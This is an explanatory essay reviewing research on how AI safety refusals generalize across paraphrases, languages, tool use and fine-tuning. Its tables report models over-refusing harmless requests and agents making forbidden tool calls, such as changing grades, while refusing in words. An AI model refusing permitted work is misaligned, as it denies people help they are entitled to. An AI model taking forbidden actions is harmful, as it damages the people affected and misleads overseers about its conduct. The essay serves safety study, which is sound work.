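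The psychologist Cynthia Fisher disputed this interpretation in *The role of abstract syntactic knowledge in language acquisition*, arguing that a child could know the general pattern and still wait for evidence about a new verb, since many verbs don't fit it. Tomasello and Abbot-Smith (2002), in *A tale of two theories*, replied that nearly all their experiments had used verbs whose meanings allowed both patterns. But they accepted that two-year-olds may have a weak version of the general pattern. A weak version may be enough to guide where children look but not what they say. When two-year-olds hear a new verb with an object, they tend to look at a scene where one character acts on another, but they are poor at producing such sentences or acting them out with toys.

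### Refusals as narrow exceptions

If helping is the rule, a model may learn its few refusals as narrow exceptions, much as a two-year-old learns each verb in one pattern. A model that answers a harmful request in a new form would then be overgeneralizing helping and undergeneralizing refusal. This comparison is an interpretation, but it fits Bianchi and colleagues' finding that models that had learned to refuse harmful questions complied more often when the same requests were phrased as instructions.

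The comparison also suggests why such gaps can last. Children become less cautious with verbs because they keep hearing adults use them in new patterns, but a model gets examples of refusals in new forms only if developers supply them.

However, when López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model to refuse political persuasion, it became much more likely to refuse in general. So the number of topics in the training data doesn't by itself determine how far refusal spreads.

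### The same request in other words

Paraphrasing a prompt tests whether a model responds to what a user wants or to how the user words it. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) built ParaGuard, a set of about 10,000 harmless prompts, for *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* They took 2,000 prompts from OR-Bench, PHTest and one other benchmark, and generated five paraphrases of each. To keep the intent fixed, they accepted a paraphrase only if a language model that compares sentences rated it close enough in meaning to the original. The paraphrase also had to differ in wording and get a middling risk score from three automatic classifiers.

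For each prompt a model refused, the researchers found the five most similar prompts it answered. They gave each pair a confusion score, based on differences in how the model represented the words and how well it could predict them. A refusal counted as severely confused if its average score was at least 0.75.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Refusals counted as severely confused |
|---|---|---|
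| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 50.1% |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 8.2% | 29.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.3% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.8% | 20.7% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.7% | 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.7% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.9% | 2.5% |

Mistral 7B refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 500, but 204 of Mistral's refusals counted as severely confused, compared with only two of Qwen's.

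The real difference is probably smaller than this. Mistral's average confusion score was 0.737, just below the cutoff of 0.75, and the other model's was 0.670. The measure also took the most similar answered prompts from anywhere in ParaGuard, so they weren't always paraphrases of the refused one. And a pair's score rises as the words in the two prompts become less alike, although a contradiction seems worse when the prompts are nearly the same. A simpler measure would be the share of original prompts for which a model answered some paraphrases and refused others.

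Anonto and colleagues conclude that Mistral 7B's refusals were most contradictory for low-risk paraphrases, but their figures suggest that overlap in wording with the original prompt mattered more than risk. Among paraphrases with little overlap, about 28% of refusals were severely confused when the risk score was high and 27% when it was low, though these percentages come from only 18 and 11 refusals. All the prompts in ParaGuard are harmless, so the results show that the refusal boundary is erratic but not that any model answered harmful requests.

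### How a good average can hide an erratic boundary

In an invented example, two models each receive 100 harmless requests, each worded ten ways. Model 1 refuses every wording of five requests and answers all the others. Model 2 refuses 50 requests in only one wording each. Both refuse 50 of the 1,000 prompts, or 5%.

A standard formula separates these patterns. Let p be the share of a request's wordings that a model refuses, and let r be the average of p over all the requests. Then

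r(1 − r) = variance of p + average of p(1 − p).

The left side depends only on the overall refusal rate and is 0.0475 for both models. For Model 1, all of it comes from the variance of p, which measures differences between requests. For Model 2, 0.045 of it comes from the last term, which measures differences between wordings of the same request.

Developers could correct Model 1 by adding answers to five requests. Model 2 is harder to correct, because its refusals have little to do with what the user wants. Harmful requests raise the same problem. A model that refuses 95% of harmful prompts might answer five requests in every wording or 50 requests in one wording each, and the average wouldn't show which.

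### Less common languages

A translation changes the words far more than a paraphrase does. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three open models in 23 languages, which they grouped by share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The table shows how often the models refused harmful prompts in the most common and least common groups of languages.

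| Model | Ten languages common on the web | Six languages rare on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Average | 87.9% | 43.9% |

The six rare languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. On average, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in these languages, so the main problem was failing to refuse harmful ones.

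A model might answer a harmful request in Khmer because it doesn't recognize the harm, or because it recognizes the harm and still doesn't refuse. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues used the ten common languages to compute an internal direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The direction also separated them well in the rare languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt scored higher along it than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in the rare languages had lower scores, so fewer of them reached the level at which the models usually refuse. When the researchers strengthened the signal along this direction, the models refused many, but not all, of the harmful prompts they had previously failed to refuse.

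A model's representation of harm may be strong enough for a researcher to detect but too weak to make the model refuse. This loosely resembles Tomasello and Abbot-Smith's account of two-year-olds.

If so, a model may need only a few examples in each language. Aziz and colleagues built a classifier from the models' activations, adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in each rare language, and used it to decide when to strengthen or weaken the refusal signal. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts grew from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

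These models were small, and none was recent. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), an exercise with human annotators, found that safeguards in other languages were generally only slightly weaker than in English, and that the difference varied with the type of harm. Results from one set of languages may not apply to others. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) points out that earlier evidence for a universal refusal direction came from languages that differed in family and script but not enough in how much training data they had.

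Refusals are also harder to count in rare languages. In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) created safe and unsafe prompts about the same situations in ten African languages, and native speakers checked them. Models scored below 60% on a measure of appropriate behaviour that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Many responses were harmless only because they were too poor to be useful. A tester who counted only harmful answers would treat these failures as successful refusals. This protection could disappear as the models got better at the language.

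Over-refusal can depend on language too, but it was rare in a recent test of medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 questions in each of nine languages. GPT-4o refused 2% in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. The newer GPT-5.4 refused only two of the 3,600 questions, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

### From chat to tools

An agent can do harm through its actions, whatever it says in its reply. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether refusals carried over to tool use in finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave five open models each harmful request as a chat message, then a matching version with relevant tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. They used fixed rules to check every tool call for forbidden actions.

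| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |

Qwen and Llama refused about equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely as Llama's to fail when the models had tools. Command R looks safest partly because it seldom used tools. It called one for only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

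A system prompt with explicit safety instructions helped every model. Compared with a neutral prompt, it reduced the failure rate from 25% to 3% in Gemma but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. The versions with tools mentioned those tools, so their wording differed from that of the chat messages, which may explain some of the gap.

The internal signal associated with refusal was weaker in the versions with tools in four of the five models, and unsafe calls were more likely when it was weak. Restoring the signal to its level in chat prevented 90% of Gemma's unsafe calls but only 13% to 34% of those in the other models. In most of the prevented cases, the model stopped using tools altogether. When a model still made a call, that call was unsafe at least 80% of the time. The signal therefore seems to affect whether a model acts more than how safely it acts. Llama's result needs some caution, because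 its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main test but 61% at the start of this experiment.

Larger commercial models have had the same problem. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. All six sometimes took a forbidden action and also refused the request in words. Even when the system prompt told the models to check that an action was authorized, this happened in 219 of roughly 4,500 harmful test runs. The paper scored only the final message, after the tool calls had ended, so some models may have refused too late rather than contradicted themselves while acting.

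Changing the wording of the system prompt shifted the share of runs without a forbidden call by 21 percentage points in the most stable model and 57 in the least stable. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of private information, but the models attempted such calls just as often.

Newer models may do better, as Claude Sonnet 5 did in Anthropic's coding tool, and Kutasov and colleagues found that training in chat can also improve agents' behaviour. But a high refusal rate in chat is not good evidence that an agent will act safely.

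### A supportive style that may not carry over

Training a model to give better refusals can also change which requests it refuses. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5 27B to refuse more supportively on suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. They wrote 14 responses based on methods from psychology. Each declined the request, suggested a step the person could take, listed sources of help and ended with encouragement. They paired these responses with 8,019 prompts and used 7,019 of the pairs for training.

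On new prompts from the same five areas, the trained model refused every time, up from 90.6% before training, and nearly always suggested a source of help. But its responses became less relevant to the person's situation, and it sometimes treated factual questions as crises. The training data used only fourteen responses for thousands of prompts, which probably did little to teach the model to adapt to what each person had said.

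The results on XSTest were very different. The supportive system prompt in the table describes the same style of refusal, without any training.

| Version of Qwen3.5 27B | Safe questions refused | Unsafe questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| Original with supportive system prompt | 24.0% | 78.5% |
| Fine-tuned | 3.6% | 17.0% |

Barmina and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned refusals generalized poorly beyond the five areas, but this doesn't explain all their results. On their view, the model learned a response to certain topics and lost some of its earlier refusals. Yet on SORRY-Bench, which covers 44 kinds of harm, the fine-tuned model complied with none of 403 harmful requests, while the original complied with 17%. Some of XSTest's unsafe questions are about killing people, which falls within the area of violence.

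The scoring may account for part of the difference. Refusals of safe and unsafe questions both fell by just over 70%, as would happen if the XSTest judge, a small language model, missed most refusals in the new style. The SORRY-Bench judge had an easier task because it only had to decide whether a response fulfilled the harmful request. Reading the XSTest responses would settle the question.

### Long conversations

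Barmina and colleagues tested only single messages and list longer conversations among the open problems. A person in a crisis may talk to a model for hours, and the danger may become clear only gradually. If a model has learned refusals mainly from single requests, a harmful purpose that emerges over many messages is another form of request that is new to it.

A useful experiment would make the same request at the start of a conversation and after 20 or 50 unrelated messages, using both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them. If refusals of both fell by similar amounts, the model would have become less cautious in general. If only refusals of harmful requests fell, it would have become worse at telling the two apart. A separate set of conversations could test whether the model uses relevant information from earlier messages.

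### Both errors in one model

A model can answer prompts it should refuse and also refuse harmless ones. *IndicSafe* (2026) found that several models, including Claude Sonnet 4, had a lower share of responses rated safe in Odia, Gujarati and Kannada than in more widely used South Asian languages. Some of that drop may reflect refusals and unclear responses, which the study counted separately from safe ones. A Mistral model refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

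A model can both refuse harmless requests and comply with harmful ones when it relies on a feature that only partly matches harm. In an invented example, a model's log-odds of refusal start at −4. They rise by 4 if a request contains alarming words and by 3 if it is harmful. Developers could make the model more cautious by adding 2 to the log-odds for every request. Or they could change what it relies on, so that alarming words add only 1 and harm adds 6.

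| Request | Original refusal rate | More cautious | Relies more on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, with alarming words | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| Harmful, without alarming words | 27% | 73% | 88% |
| Harmless, with alarming words | 50% | 88% | 5% |
| Harmless, without alarming words | 2% | 12% | 2% |

The original model refuses half the harmless requests that contain alarming words and answers most of the harmful requests that don't. Extra caution makes it answer fewer harmful requests but refuse more harmless ones, while relying more on harm reduces both errors. Differences in overall caution would also help explain why, in Cui and colleagues' tests, models that refused more toxic prompts usually refused more harmless ones.

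Experiments by Aziz and colleagues suggest that some models already represent harm quite well but don't use that information consistently. A level of caution that works in English may then be too low in Khmer. This can't explain every error. Maskey and colleagues found different internal directions for over-refusals, which suggests that a model may rely on several imperfect features.

XSTest can't fully distinguish these possibilities. Its safe and unsafe questions mostly use the same alarming words, so it tests whether a model can recognize harm when those words are present. It is a much weaker test of how a model handles harmful requests in plain language, so a model could regularly answer them and still score well.
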